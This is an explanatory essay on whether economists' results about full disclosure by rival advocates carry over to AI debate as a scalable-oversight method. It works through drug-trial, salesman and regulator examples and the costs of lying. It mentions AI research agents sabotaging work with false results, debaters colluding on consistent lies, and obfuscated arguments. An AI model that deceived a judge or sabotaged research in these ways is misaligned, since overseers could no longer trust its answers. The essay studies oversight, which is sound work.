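# Do economic guarantees of full disclosure by rival advocates hold for AI debate?

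## What is AI debate, and why compare it with rival advocates in economics?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks a winner. The developer trains both systems to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that each system, in trying to win, would point out the other's errors and give the judge enough information to decide correctly, even on a question the judge could not have answered alone.

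Economists studied much the same hope three decades earlier, with firms and lobbyists in place of AI systems. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that it holds only under some conditions, which may help identify what AI debate would need to succeed.

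### Deciding on the word of interested parties

The underlying problem is that the people who best understand a choice often have a stake in the outcome. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime than some of its competitors. Every figure on the chart may be right, but the customer doesn't know what the salesman left out.

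Economists model such situations as disclosure games (Milgrom calls them persuasion games). One or more informed parties hold evidence and choose what to reveal to a decision maker, who then acts. The informed parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, unlike in cheap talk, where a speaker can make any claim, true or not, without penalty. Economists predict what will happen by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The outcome is called full revelation if the decision maker chooses as if they knew everything the informed parties know.

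A single advocate who cannot forge evidence can still mislead a trusting listener by leaving some of it out. For example, a company seeking approval for a drug in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency's files include trials that journals leave out. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared those files with the journals. For the antidepressant vilazodone, the FDA had seven trials on file and judged two of them positive. Only those two appeared in journals. Pooling the published results gives an effect size, a standardised measure of the drug's advantage over placebo, of 0.28, while the FDA's data give 0.16. A doctor who relied on the journals could have overestimated the drug's benefit by three quarters, even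 if everything in them was true.

The size of that distortion is debatable, since the gap nearly vanishes when Turner and colleagues count only the doses that the FDA unambiguously approved. The selective reporting is much harder to dispute. For four newer antidepressants, journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 others. For twelve older drugs, they accurately reported 4 of the 37 trials that were not positive.

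The doctor's mistake is called selection neglect, which means treating the evidence one is shown as if nobody had chosen it. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) works out how a single AI adviser that knows the right answer would behave towards a listener who makes this mistake. The listener keeps a score for each possible answer, starting at the logarithm of the probability the listener initially gives it. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of the answer it supports, or 1 + λ if that answer is true, so λ measures how much easier the truth is to support than a falsehood. At the end, the listener picks the answer with the highest score.

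Suppose there are two answers, the listener gives the true one a probability of 10% and the false one 90%, and λ is 0.5. The false answer starts ahead by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. One piece of evidence for the true answer makes up only 1.5 of that, so the listener still picks the false one. An adviser that mainly wants its own answer chosen therefore does better to recommend the false answer from the start. In a longer conversation, an honest adviser could catch up with two pieces of evidence, but an adviser with even a slight preference for the listener being wrong could use the same time to build support for the false answer.

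When a second adviser wants the opposite outcome, each adviser has a reason to mention what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition alone is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated decision maker, but that it can reduce or even eliminate the need for scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

### The debate game

The game that Irving and colleagues describe has five parts:

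1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. A suitable instruction would be to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other side's equal loss, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

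AI debate trains a system by self-play, the method behind the strongest chess and Go programs. The system debates a copy of itself many times, and learning shifts it towards whatever wins. The debates are mainly for training. Once trained, the system can state its answer without going through the rest of the debate.

In their running example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten the answer she committed to.

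The debate follows one line through a very large tree of possible arguments, so no one ever lists all the considerations for and against each destination. The judge treats the result as evidence about the whole tree, assuming that a strong opponent would have taken a better branch if there had been one. This assumption makes a short debate useful, but it depends heavily on the opponent's skill.

Debate then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it is true, a debater that lies should expect to lose, and there is some hope that in every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. AI debate therefore rests on a hypothesis, whereas economists could prove their disclosure result, partly because the rules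 of a disclosure game forbid forgery. An AI debater can write any sentence, and it is penalized for a false one only if the opponent exposes it and the judge follows the exposure.

Sornwanee's model shows how much depends on the claim. When two debaters face the trusting listener, with two possible answers and many rounds, both name whichever answer is even slightly easier to support. They name the true answer if it has that advantage, even if each would mildly prefer the listener to be wrong, and the false answer if it does, even if each would mildly prefer the listener to be right.

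Irving and colleagues offered two kinds of support for the idea that debate favors the truth. One is a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. If the judge is a fast, error-free algorithm instead of a human, and the debaters have unlimited computing power, optimal play can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, far beyond what the judge could solve alone. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, along with the count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and they continue down to a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers this takes about n steps, and the judge only has to check some sums and whether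 one number is prime. Human judges are slower and make mistakes, and real debaters have limits, so Irving and colleagues treat the theorem as an analogy.

The other support is a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image chose three pixels each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge now chose the true digit for 88.9% of images. With four pixels in all, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

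This setup was close to a disclosure game, because the liar could pick misleading pixels but could not fake them. The result is therefore better evidence about selective disclosure than about false statements in ordinary language, where the central claim most needs support.

### Why anyone would supervise AI this way

Developers train AI models partly through human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. This is part of a wider problem called scalable oversight, which is how to give accurate feedback to systems whose supervisors lack the skill or time to judge their work.

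In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. They worry that the agent might sabotage the work by producing false results. A supervisor who had to redo each task to check it would gain little from using the agent. An equally capable rival AI, rewarded for finding flaws, might point them out in a form the supervisor can assess. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion program has chosen a good move but can watch two copies of the program play on from there and count the score at the end.

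Nobody has yet made a complete argument that this works. Buhl and colleagues say a strong safety case of this kind is not currently possible. Such a case would need, among other things, reliable human judgments, evidence that training reaches an equilibrium, and a protocol in which a debater cannot win with an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find.

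To find out whether the second debater adds anything, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. A single consultant, either an AI system or a human expert, argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They also give the consultant twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that the judge reads as much argument as in a debate. The furnace salesman's customer also hears from only one interested party, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same situation.

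However, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) says consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The study also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer. This is closer to how people use AI systems, and a model that usually gets the answer right will usually argue for the right one.

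### What has to carry over

Economists have begun to apply their tools directly to AI systems. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, model an AI agent that can hide its capabilities but cannot fake ones it lacks. This applies the rule of a disclosure game to skills. In AI debate, the debaters correspond to the advocates and the judge to the decision maker. AI debate seems to have one advantage over lobbying, because a developer writes the debaters' rewards and can make them exactly opposed, at least as written, whereas a lobbyist arrives with interests already formed.

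Even if AI debate matched the economic models perfectly, the guarantee of full revelation would cover only the judge's decision. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. These choices can influence what the judge believes about other matters.

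For the economists' result to support even the narrower hope of correct verdicts, AI debate has to meet five conditions:

- *Verifiable claims.* The judge needs evidence that a debater cannot fake. Irving and colleagues remark that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.
- *Room for the evidence.* Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who asks two economists for four historical examples each, for and against raising the minimum wage. One economist has 32 to draw on and the other has 8. Both can easily produce four, so the examples by themselves tell the politician nothing about which side has more.
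- *Informed advocates.* Each debater has to know, or be able to find, what is wrong with the other's case. If one is much stronger than the other, it may be able to lie in ways its opponent cannot refute.
- *Opposed payoffs.* Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, and rejected the idea because the two could then collude on a consistent set of lies.
- *A competent judge.* A listener can be naive about how advocates select their evidence and still need to understand the evidence itself. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be very hard to dislodge.

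## Under what conditions do rival advocates reveal everything?

Economists first worked out when a single seller would reveal everything. A buyer who is suspicious and knowledgeable enough can get all the evidence from a seller without a rival's help. Competition matters when the decision maker lacks that suspicion or knowledge.

### One seller and a sceptical buyer

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. As in any disclosure game, the salesman cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check them in a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. His report must be true, but it can be exact or so vague that it is uninformative. The buyer then decides how much to buy, and the salesman's commission rises with the amount.

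Suppose a machine is worth $200, $500 or $1,100 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the salesman has a test certificate that shows which. The buyer pays whatever they expect the machine to be worth. If every salesman hid the certificate, the buyer would pay the average, $600. That cannot last:

1. A salesman with a $1,100 machine does better to show the certificate.
2. Silence now means that the machine is worth $200 or $500, so the buyer pays a silent salesman only $350. A salesman with a $500 machine, who at first gained by hiding the certificate, now shows it too.
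3. Only the $200 machines are left, and the buyer pays a silent salesman $200.

Economists call this process unravelling. The buyer takes silence as bad news, so every seller whose news is better than the worst possible discloses it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits the result to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, and gives its main condition, that the seller can prove any true claim.

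Milgrom proves the general result directly, without going step by step. The salesman can always report all the data, so in equilibrium, whatever he reports must lead the buyer to value the product at least as highly as the full data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average. Since the buyer's valuations are never too low, any that were too high would make the average too high, so every valuation must be right.

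The proof has to exclude an odd equilibrium in which the buyer has decided to ignore the salesman, so the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, even an unexpected one. In equilibrium, the buyer then shows "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as possible.

To take that attitude, the buyer needs knowledge as well as suspicion. In this model, the buyer can in effect check a salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Suppose instead that a quarter of salesmen have no certificate, whatever their machine is worth, and cannot prove that they lack one. Salesmen with $500 and $1,100 certificates still show them, but silence no longer proves that a machine is bad. The buyer pays a silent salesman $400, so a salesman hiding a $200 certificate gets twice what his machine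 is worth. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) uses the same assumption, following a 1985 model by Dye, to stop unravelling.

Unravelling can also fail because the buyer has too few ways to respond. If the price is fixed at $550, the buyer can only take the machine or leave it. The average machine is worth $600, so a buyer may well buy from a silent salesman. A salesman with a $1,100 machine then gains nothing by showing the certificate, so unravelling never starts, and two buyers in three overpay. In a second equilibrium, the buyer refuses to buy without a certificate and never overpays. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the buyer infers from silence. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies buyers and voters who choose from a finite set of actions, and concludes that full revelation may not be the only relevant outcome even if the sender can prove any true fact.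 The judge in an AI debate also chooses from a finite set, often just two answers.

### What a rival adds

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary for full disclosure if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the parties want. If the decision maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition alone is not generally enough.

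Two furnace salesmen, for example, may compete hard for an order while neither mentions that a heat pump would cost the customer less than either furnace, because both want to sell a furnace. A suspicious customer might ask why nobody has brought up the alternatives, but a trusting one will buy a furnace.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give a condition for full revelation that they draw from Milgrom and Roberts. If advocates can prove what they say, and in every state (the facts that bear on the decision) at least one advocate wants that state known, then full revelation is the only equilibrium.

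Sufficiently opposed interests help to supply such a sender, since a mistake that helps one party then hurts another. Milgrom and Roberts identify a second situation in which competition can replace scepticism: the decision maker, like an arbitrator, is trying to advance the parties' welfare. If an arbitrator's uninformed choice leaves the parties worse off in total than an informed one would, at least one of them must be worse off, and that party will speak up. In either situation, the decision maker may not need strategic sense or much prior knowledge. In other situations, full disclosure may require both competition and scepticism.

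The advocates' interests need not be completely opposed. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, consider a receiver who should act if some quantity is above zero. One sender wants the receiver to act even when the quantity is somewhat below zero, and the other only when it is somewhat above. The first sender therefore agrees with the receiver whenever the quantity is above zero, and the second whenever it is below. If the senders can prove the value, one of them always wants to, and the receiver acts correctly in every equilibrium.

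The result fails if the same two senders engage in cheap talk. There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores both senders, and there can be another in which it listens to only one. Sanesi and Vaccari's benchmark is an equilibrium in which each sender recommends the action it prefers. The receiver then learns whether the senders agree, but when they disagree, it must act on the average of all the cases in which they would disagree. AI debate falls between proof and cheap talk, since a judge can check some claims and not others.

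### Three drug trials

An example shows how much difference a rival can make. A company has run three trials of a drug, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the drug deserves approval if at least two were positive. Nobody can forge a result. The judge does not know how many trials were run and approves the drug if the positive results they are shown outnumber the negative ones.

If only the company appears, it shows the positive results and leaves out the rest. The judge approves every drug with at least one positive trial, which is seven in eight, although only half deserve approval. The wrongly approved drugs have one positive trial and two negative ones, and make up three eighths of the total.

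If the company faces a rival firm that holds the same three results and wants the drug rejected, the judge decides every case correctly without considering why each side chose the results it showed. If one trial was positive, the company shows it, the rival shows the two negative ones, and the judge rejects the drug. If two were positive, the company shows both, the rival has only one negative result to show, and the judge approves the drug.

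A sceptical judge could do equally well with the company alone by insisting on two positive results, but only if the judge knew there were three trials. If the company had secretly run ten, with the same even odds, about 99% of drugs would have at least two positive results. With the rival present, the judge can count the positive and negative results without being sceptical or knowing how many trials were run, provided that the drug deserves approval whenever most results are positive.

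The judge need not see all the evidence. If all three trials were positive, the company can show one and stop, because the rival has no negative result to show. This still counts as full revelation because the other two results would not have changed the judge's decision.

### The minimax argument

The general reason is a property of zero-sum games. The argument here is a reconstruction for two advocates, and Milgrom and Roberts's own proof may differ. Let d* be the decision the judge would make with all the evidence, and let u₁(d) and u₂(d) be the two advocates' payoffs from a decision d. For every d, u₁(d) + u₂(d) = c, where c is a constant.

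1. Each advocate can show evidence that leads the judge to d*, whatever the other advocate adds. In the drug example, either side can put all three results on the table.
2. In equilibrium, the first advocate therefore gets at least u₁(d*), since it would otherwise switch to showing that evidence. For the same reason, the second gets at least u₂(d*).
3. The two equilibrium payoffs add up to c, and so do u₁(d*) and u₂(d*). If one advocate got more than d* would give it, the other would get less, which contradicts step 2.
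4. Each advocate therefore gets exactly what d* would give it. If there are only two possible decisions, and the advocates prefer different ones, the judge must be choosing d*.

With more than two possible decisions, step 4 needs extra support. Suppose a court should award $50,000 in damages but instead tosses a coin between nothing and $100,000. If both sides care only about the average award, each does as well under the coin toss as under the right award, so the argument about payoffs cannot rule out the coin toss.

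The four steps don't depend on what the judge thinks of the advocates' motives, so they cover a judge who takes evidence at face value. They also require less of the advocates than they seem to, because when the facts favour the company, it can secure approval however well or badly the rival plays. Computer scientists reason in the same way about AI debate when they require completeness, meaning that an honest debater can win when defending a true claim, and soundness, meaning that an honest opponent can defeat a false one.

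The zero-sum requirement is also less restrictive than it sounds when there are only two possible decisions. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, point out that if the advocates care only about which decision the receiver makes, and at least two of them prefer different decisions, rescaling their payoffs makes the game zero-sum without changing what anyone would do. Two lobbyists on opposite sides of a yes-or-no vote therefore meet the requirement, even if one cares far more about the outcome than the other.

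The argument depends most on step 1, which assumes that an advocate has the proof, can show it, and will convince the judge with it. Step 2 assumes that the advocates have reached an equilibrium, and step 3 assumes that their payoffs are opposed. The table shows what happens in the drug example when these assumptions are broken one at a time, with both advocates present. When none are broken, the judge makes no mistakes.

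| What fails | Change to the example | Drugs judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Having the proof | The rival finds each negative result only half the time | 9% |
| Showing it | Each side may show only one result | 38% |
| Its deciding the judge | The judge disregards the rival's results | 38% |
| Opposed payoffs | The rival sells a similar drug and wants this one approved too | 38% |
| Equilibrium | The rival shows its negative results in only half the cases | 19% |

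With no rival, the judge had an error rate of 38%. The kind of mistake can vary, though. When each side may show only one result, the judge wrongly rejects good drugs, because a company with two positive trials cannot show the second.

The rival with patchy information does surprisingly well mainly because the judge rejects the drug on a tie, so one negative result is enough to stop a drug with a single positive trial. If the judge approved on ties instead, the error rate would be about 30%, though it would still be zero with a fully informed rival. The judge's default therefore matters a good deal only when one of the advocates doesn't know everything.

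According to *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, most earlier economic work on disclosure by several senders avoids this problem by assuming that all the informed senders have identical information. One exception is a 1998 result by Shin, which Gentzkow and Kamenica cite, on two opposed advocates who each hold a separate piece of verifiable evidence. Together they always give the receiver more information than the receiver would get by observing one such piece directly. This falls short of full revelation, but it suggests that opposed advocates can be useful even when neither knows the whole truth.

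Equilibrium is another thing economists tend to assume, and then reason from. An AI developer has to get there by training.

### When advocates choose what evidence to create

In the drug example, the trials were already finished. Advocates often also decide which studies to run, and the effect of competition then depends on what each advocate can investigate.

Gentzkow and Kamenica study senders who start knowing no more than the receiver. Each chooses an experiment, at no cost, and everyone sees the results. In their main example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company can either reveal nothing or let every patient find out whether its drug works for them. The table gives the share of all patients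 who buy from each company, with company A first.

| | B reveals nothing | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **A reveals nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **A reveals** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If company A alone reveals, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works. Among the rest, those who always buy something go to company B, whose drug they know nothing about. Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. Competition here prevents the disclosure it was supposed to produce. If the two companies colluded to maximise their combined sales, both would reveal, and patients would learn everything.

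The trouble is that neither company can say anything about the other's drug. If each could test both drugs, each would want to expose the other's, and full revelation would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition they call Blackwell-connectedness, after David Blackwell, who developed a way of ranking experiments by how informative they are. It holds if each sender, whatever the others do, can bring about single-handedly any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. They prove that this is exactly the condition under which competition never reveals less than collusion would, whatever the senders happen to want. (The proof covers equilibria in which senders do not randomise.)

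AI debate has the right sort of rules for full disclosure, because each debater may attack the other's answer as well as defend its own. But the rules can't guarantee that a debater is able to produce every piece of evidence its opponent could have produced, because that depends on the debater's abilities.

*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies two sellers who each see only the quality of their own product, so neither can report on the other's. A buyer chooses one product or neither. If the buyer simply picks whatever looks best after both reports, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if the buyer's prior beliefs meet certain conditions. But a buyer who commits in advance to a suitable rule for responding to the reports, possibly a randomized one, can always make honest reporting an equilibrium and get the highest payoff possible.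 A customer in a shop usually can't commit this way, whereas someone who writes a judge's instructions before training the debaters has a similar power.

Two other assumptions in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model fit AI debate less well. One is that no sender can drown out another with useless messages. The other is that all senders move at once, whereas AI debaters take turns. When senders take turns, each may withhold something it would like the receiver to know, because mentioning it would prompt the others to reveal something worse.

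The guarantees of full disclosure also leave out the cost of finding evidence, which can strengthen the case for using rival advocates. In a 1999 paper that Gentzkow and Kamenica discuss, Dewatripont and Tirole considered a principal who hires people to investigate, cannot see how hard they work, and can pay them only according to the final decision. Two advocates with opposed interests then serve the principal better than one unbiased investigator, because they either produce more information or cost less to motivate.

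### What zero-sum rivals leave out

Ravindran and Cui add zero-sum payoffs to this kind of game, with senders who carry out their experiments independently, like lobbyists who commission separate reports. Any sender can reveal everything, so by a minimax argument each gets at least the payoff that full revelation would give them. Because the payoffs are zero-sum, none can get more. This settles the payoffs but not what the receiver learns, so they also show that if a sender's evidence leaves any doubt that matters to the outcome, some sender can exploit it.

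Suppose a judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 60%, and 30% of defendants are guilty. Under full revelation, the prosecutor wins 30% of cases. If the defence instead commissions a study that never proves guilt or innocence, and whose most favourable result divides the odds of guilt by four, the prosecutor can respond with a test that completely clears two thirds of defendants and leaves the judge 90% sure that each of the others is guilty. For those others, the defence's best result lowers the odds of guilt from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%, so the judge still convicts. The prosecutor now wins a third of all cases, more than the 30% under full revelation. The defence would have done better to reveal everything, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

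The same reasoning works whenever some sender cares how the receiver's doubt is resolved. Ravindran and Cui express this as a condition on payoffs. For any two states, a sender's payoff can be plotted against the receiver's belief, from certainty in one state to certainty in the other. If the plot is a straight line, the sender neither gains nor loses on average by revealing which of the two is true. Payoffs are "globally nonlinear" if, for every pair of states, at least one sender's plot is not straight. Ravindran and Cui prove that the receiver learns the state in every equilibrium if and only if payoffs are globally nonlinear.

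Straight lines, which they regard as a rare exception, are common when the receiver has few choices. If the receiver picks from a finite list of actions, and nobody is indifferent between any two of them in any state, the condition holds only if the best action is different in every state. That is impossible when there are more states than actions. The judge in the drug example has two actions but four possible states, because the number of positive trials can be anything from zero to three. Neither side has a reason to reveal whether the number was two or three, because the judge would approve the drug in either case.

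The receiver still takes the right action in every equilibrium, but the advocates may withhold information that would not have changed that action. In AI debate, if all the other conditions held, a judge choosing between two answers could count on reaching the right one, but might not learn how close the question was or which of several good reasons settled it. Anyone who also wanted that information would have to make winning the debate depend on providing it.

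Ravindran and Cui also show that as payoffs approach zero-sum, the information revealed in equilibrium approaches full revelation, provided the payoffs are globally nonlinear in the limit. Full revelation also survives the addition of senders with other interests, as long as some group of senders has zero-sum payoffs that meet this condition. A decision maker who can add one adviser to an existing group should therefore pick whoever disagrees with the group most.

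If senders can choose from only a few experiments, adding a zero-sum rival can reduce the information the receiver gets. But a single kind of experiment is enough for full disclosure if it meets a mild technical condition and each sender can repeat it as often as they like.

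## Can a judge verify what AI debaters say?

The drug company in the earlier example could hide a failed trial but not invent a successful one. A language model can write that all three trials were positive, whatever the actual results. If the judge cannot tell real results from invented ones, a debater gains no advantage from arguing for the true answer, and the minimax argument fails at its first step.

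### When the judge can check nothing

Suppose that two debaters care only about winning, and that the judge knows nothing about the question except what they say. The judge follows some rule, however subtle, for turning their words into a verdict. The verdict then carries no information:

1. For each pair of strategies the debaters might use, the judge's rule gives the first debater some chance of winning. Both debaters can say anything, and the judge reacts only to their words, so these chances are the same whichever answer is true.
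2. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first debater the same chance of winning. Game theorists call this the value of the game.
3. The value depends only on the chances in step 1, so it is also the same whichever answer is true. The first debater wins as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

If the drug company and its rival can both invent results, the judge approves drugs with three positive trials exactly as often as drugs with none. Half of all drugs deserve approval, so the judge decides half the cases wrongly, compared with 38% when the company appeared alone and could not invent results.

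Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012) prove a more general version in *Implementation with partial provability*. If everyone has the same preferences and the same evidence in two states, no procedure can guarantee different outcomes in those states, however long the debate or clever the rules for who speaks when. If payoffs aren't zero-sum, a game may have several equilibria, and speakers who want to help the judge could still signal the state by using a different equilibrium in each. Zero-sum payoffs rule this out, because a debater's chance of winning is then the same in every equilibrium.

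The senders in Sanesi and Vaccari's model conveyed some information through cheap talk, but only because each sometimes preferred the same decision as the receiver. A debater rewarded only for winning benefits from a verdict in its favor whatever the truth is.

The verdict is informative only if the truth affects what the debaters can show, the penalty they face for lying, or what the judge already knows or can find out. Real judges do have some knowledge. For example, a judge who can add will catch a wrong sum. But judges know least about the questions for which people would most want AI debate, so the difficulty is greatest there.

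### When lying has a price

*Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies the middle case, in which two fully informed senders can lie, but bigger lies cost them more. In the drug example, suppose a drug's net benefit is a number, and the regulator wants to approve the drug if that number is zero or more. The company wants approval, the rival wants rejection, and each reports a number without seeing the other's report. In Vaccari's worked example, winning is worth 1 to each side, the truth costs nothing to report, and each unit of exaggeration costs 1, so neither side will exaggerate by more than 1.

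The two sides cannot both be truthful all the time. If they were, a company whose drug had a benefit of −0.01 could claim +0.01 at a cost of only 0.02. The regulator would then see one report of +0.01 and one of −0.01. If it approved the drug in such cases, the company would gain by lying. If it rejected the drug, the rival could get a drug with a benefit of +0.01 rejected by reporting −0.01.

The regulator can still decide every case correctly in some equilibria, but they are strange. In one, it rejects every drug unless the company reports a benefit of at least 1. A company with a harmful drug would have to exaggerate by more than 1, which would cost more than approval is worth, so it doesn't try. A company whose drug has a benefit of 0.25 reports 1, because the exaggeration costs it 0.75 and approval is worth 1. The rival always tells the truth.

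Now suppose the company with the 0.25 drug reports 0.25, so that both reports are the same. For the equilibrium to hold, the regulator must still reject the drug, because otherwise the company would have no reason to exaggerate. The regulator must therefore believe the drug is probably harmful, even though the rival, which wants it rejected, has just called it beneficial. That could happen only if both sides had abandoned their usual strategies at once and the rival had paid to argue against its own interest. A more sensible regulator would assume that only the company had changed its strategy, believe the rival and approve the drug. The company would then stop exaggerating, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

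Vaccari proves that every equilibrium in which the decision maker always chooses correctly has this weakness. None survives if the decision maker blames a surprise on one sender whenever one sender could explain it, or if there is a small chance that the decision maker misreads a report.

In the equilibrium that survives in the worked example, the regulator weighs the two reports equally and approves the drug if their average is at least zero. If the drug's benefit is above 0.5, the rival would have to spend more than 1 to get it rejected, so both sides tell the truth. If the benefit is 0.25, neither side can settle on one report. When the company is truthful, the rival wants to lie, so the company wants to exaggerate enough to block the lie. But once the rival gives up lying, the company would rather save its money and tell the truth. Both sides therefore randomise. Each tells the truth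 half the time, and otherwise the company reports a number between 0.25 and 0.75 and the rival reports one between −0.75 and −0.25. The regulator wrongly rejects the drug three times in eight.

The same calculation works for other drugs and other costs of lying. Let θ be the drug's benefit and k the cost of each unit of exaggeration. The two sides lie only if θ is within 1/(2k) of zero, and the regulator's error rate is then (1 − 4k²θ²)/2. Doubling k therefore halves the range of drugs on which the regulator can err. As k grows, that range shrinks towards zero, and the outcome approaches that of a disclosure game. As k falls towards zero, the error rate for every drug rises towards a half, as in cheap talk.

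Part of the problem is that the regulator, like most judges in AI debate, has only two choices, so a sender only needs to push the regulator past a threshold. Vaccari contrasts this with earlier models in which the decision maker chooses from a continuous range. In those models, senders exaggerate by predictable amounts, so the decision maker can subtract the exaggeration.

In *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, Vaccari (2022) finds that taking turns helps. Suppose the company speaks first and the rival hears its claim before replying. If the company calls its drug beneficial, the regulator approves it unless the rival replies with −1 or lower. When the benefit is really 0.25, that reply would cost the rival 1.25, more than winning is worth, so the company's true claim stands. When the benefit is really −0.25, the same reply would cost only 0.75 and the rival would win, so the company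 has nothing to gain by lying. In this equilibrium, both sides tell the truth and the regulator always makes the right decision.

AI debaters already take turns, but the judge in this scheme also has to set the right threshold for a reply to overturn a claim. If a reply of −0.5 were enough, the rival could gain by overturning some true claims. If the reply had to be −2, the rival would lose more than it gained by answering some false claims. The judge therefore needs to know how much a debater loses by lying.

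### What could make lying costly for an AI debater?

Vaccari is referring to the time and effort it takes to misrepresent something, and to the reputation and future influence that may be lost by doing so. Neither applies easily to AI debate. A language model can write a false sentence as quickly as a true one, and a debater in training has no reputation to lose if the judge considers each debate afresh. Earlier training may have left a model reluctant to lie, but if that reluctance makes it lose debates, training it to win will tend to remove the reluctance.

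Lying might still take skill, because a false answer has to fit everything else the judge knows, and a long debate gives a liar more chances to make a mistake. Irving and colleagues' central claim is similar: lying is harder than refuting a lie. That may become less true as debaters improve.

A developer can also penalize lying directly by deducting reward whenever a check catches a false statement. Suppose a lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the check catches it one time in ten. To deter the lie, the penalty must be worth more than three wins. A developer can set a penalty that large, but if the check also wrongly flags 1% of true statements, an honest debater loses an average of 0.03 of a win for each true statement it makes. After 20 true statements, it has lost more than half a win on average, so it would do better to say less. Simple checks also tend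 to treat all errors alike, whereas Vaccari's results depend on bigger lies carrying bigger penalties.

The most obvious penalty for lying is losing the debate after the opponent exposes the lie. But an opponent can also falsely accuse an honest debater, so liars face a greater risk of losing only if the judge can tell sound accusations from false ones. For that, the debaters need at least some evidence that they cannot fake.

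### Why refuting lies can be enough

Debaters may not need to prove much of what they say. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study informed speakers who address a decision maker in turn and can prove only some of what they know. They look for rules that lead the decision maker to the right conclusion even if he knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If he knows only that their preferences conflict, "surprisingly little provability is needed", because some speaker always has a reason to correct a mistake. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, summarises their rule as believing any claim unless another speaker refutes it. The rule cannot work with a single speaker, because nobody else is there to refute false claims.

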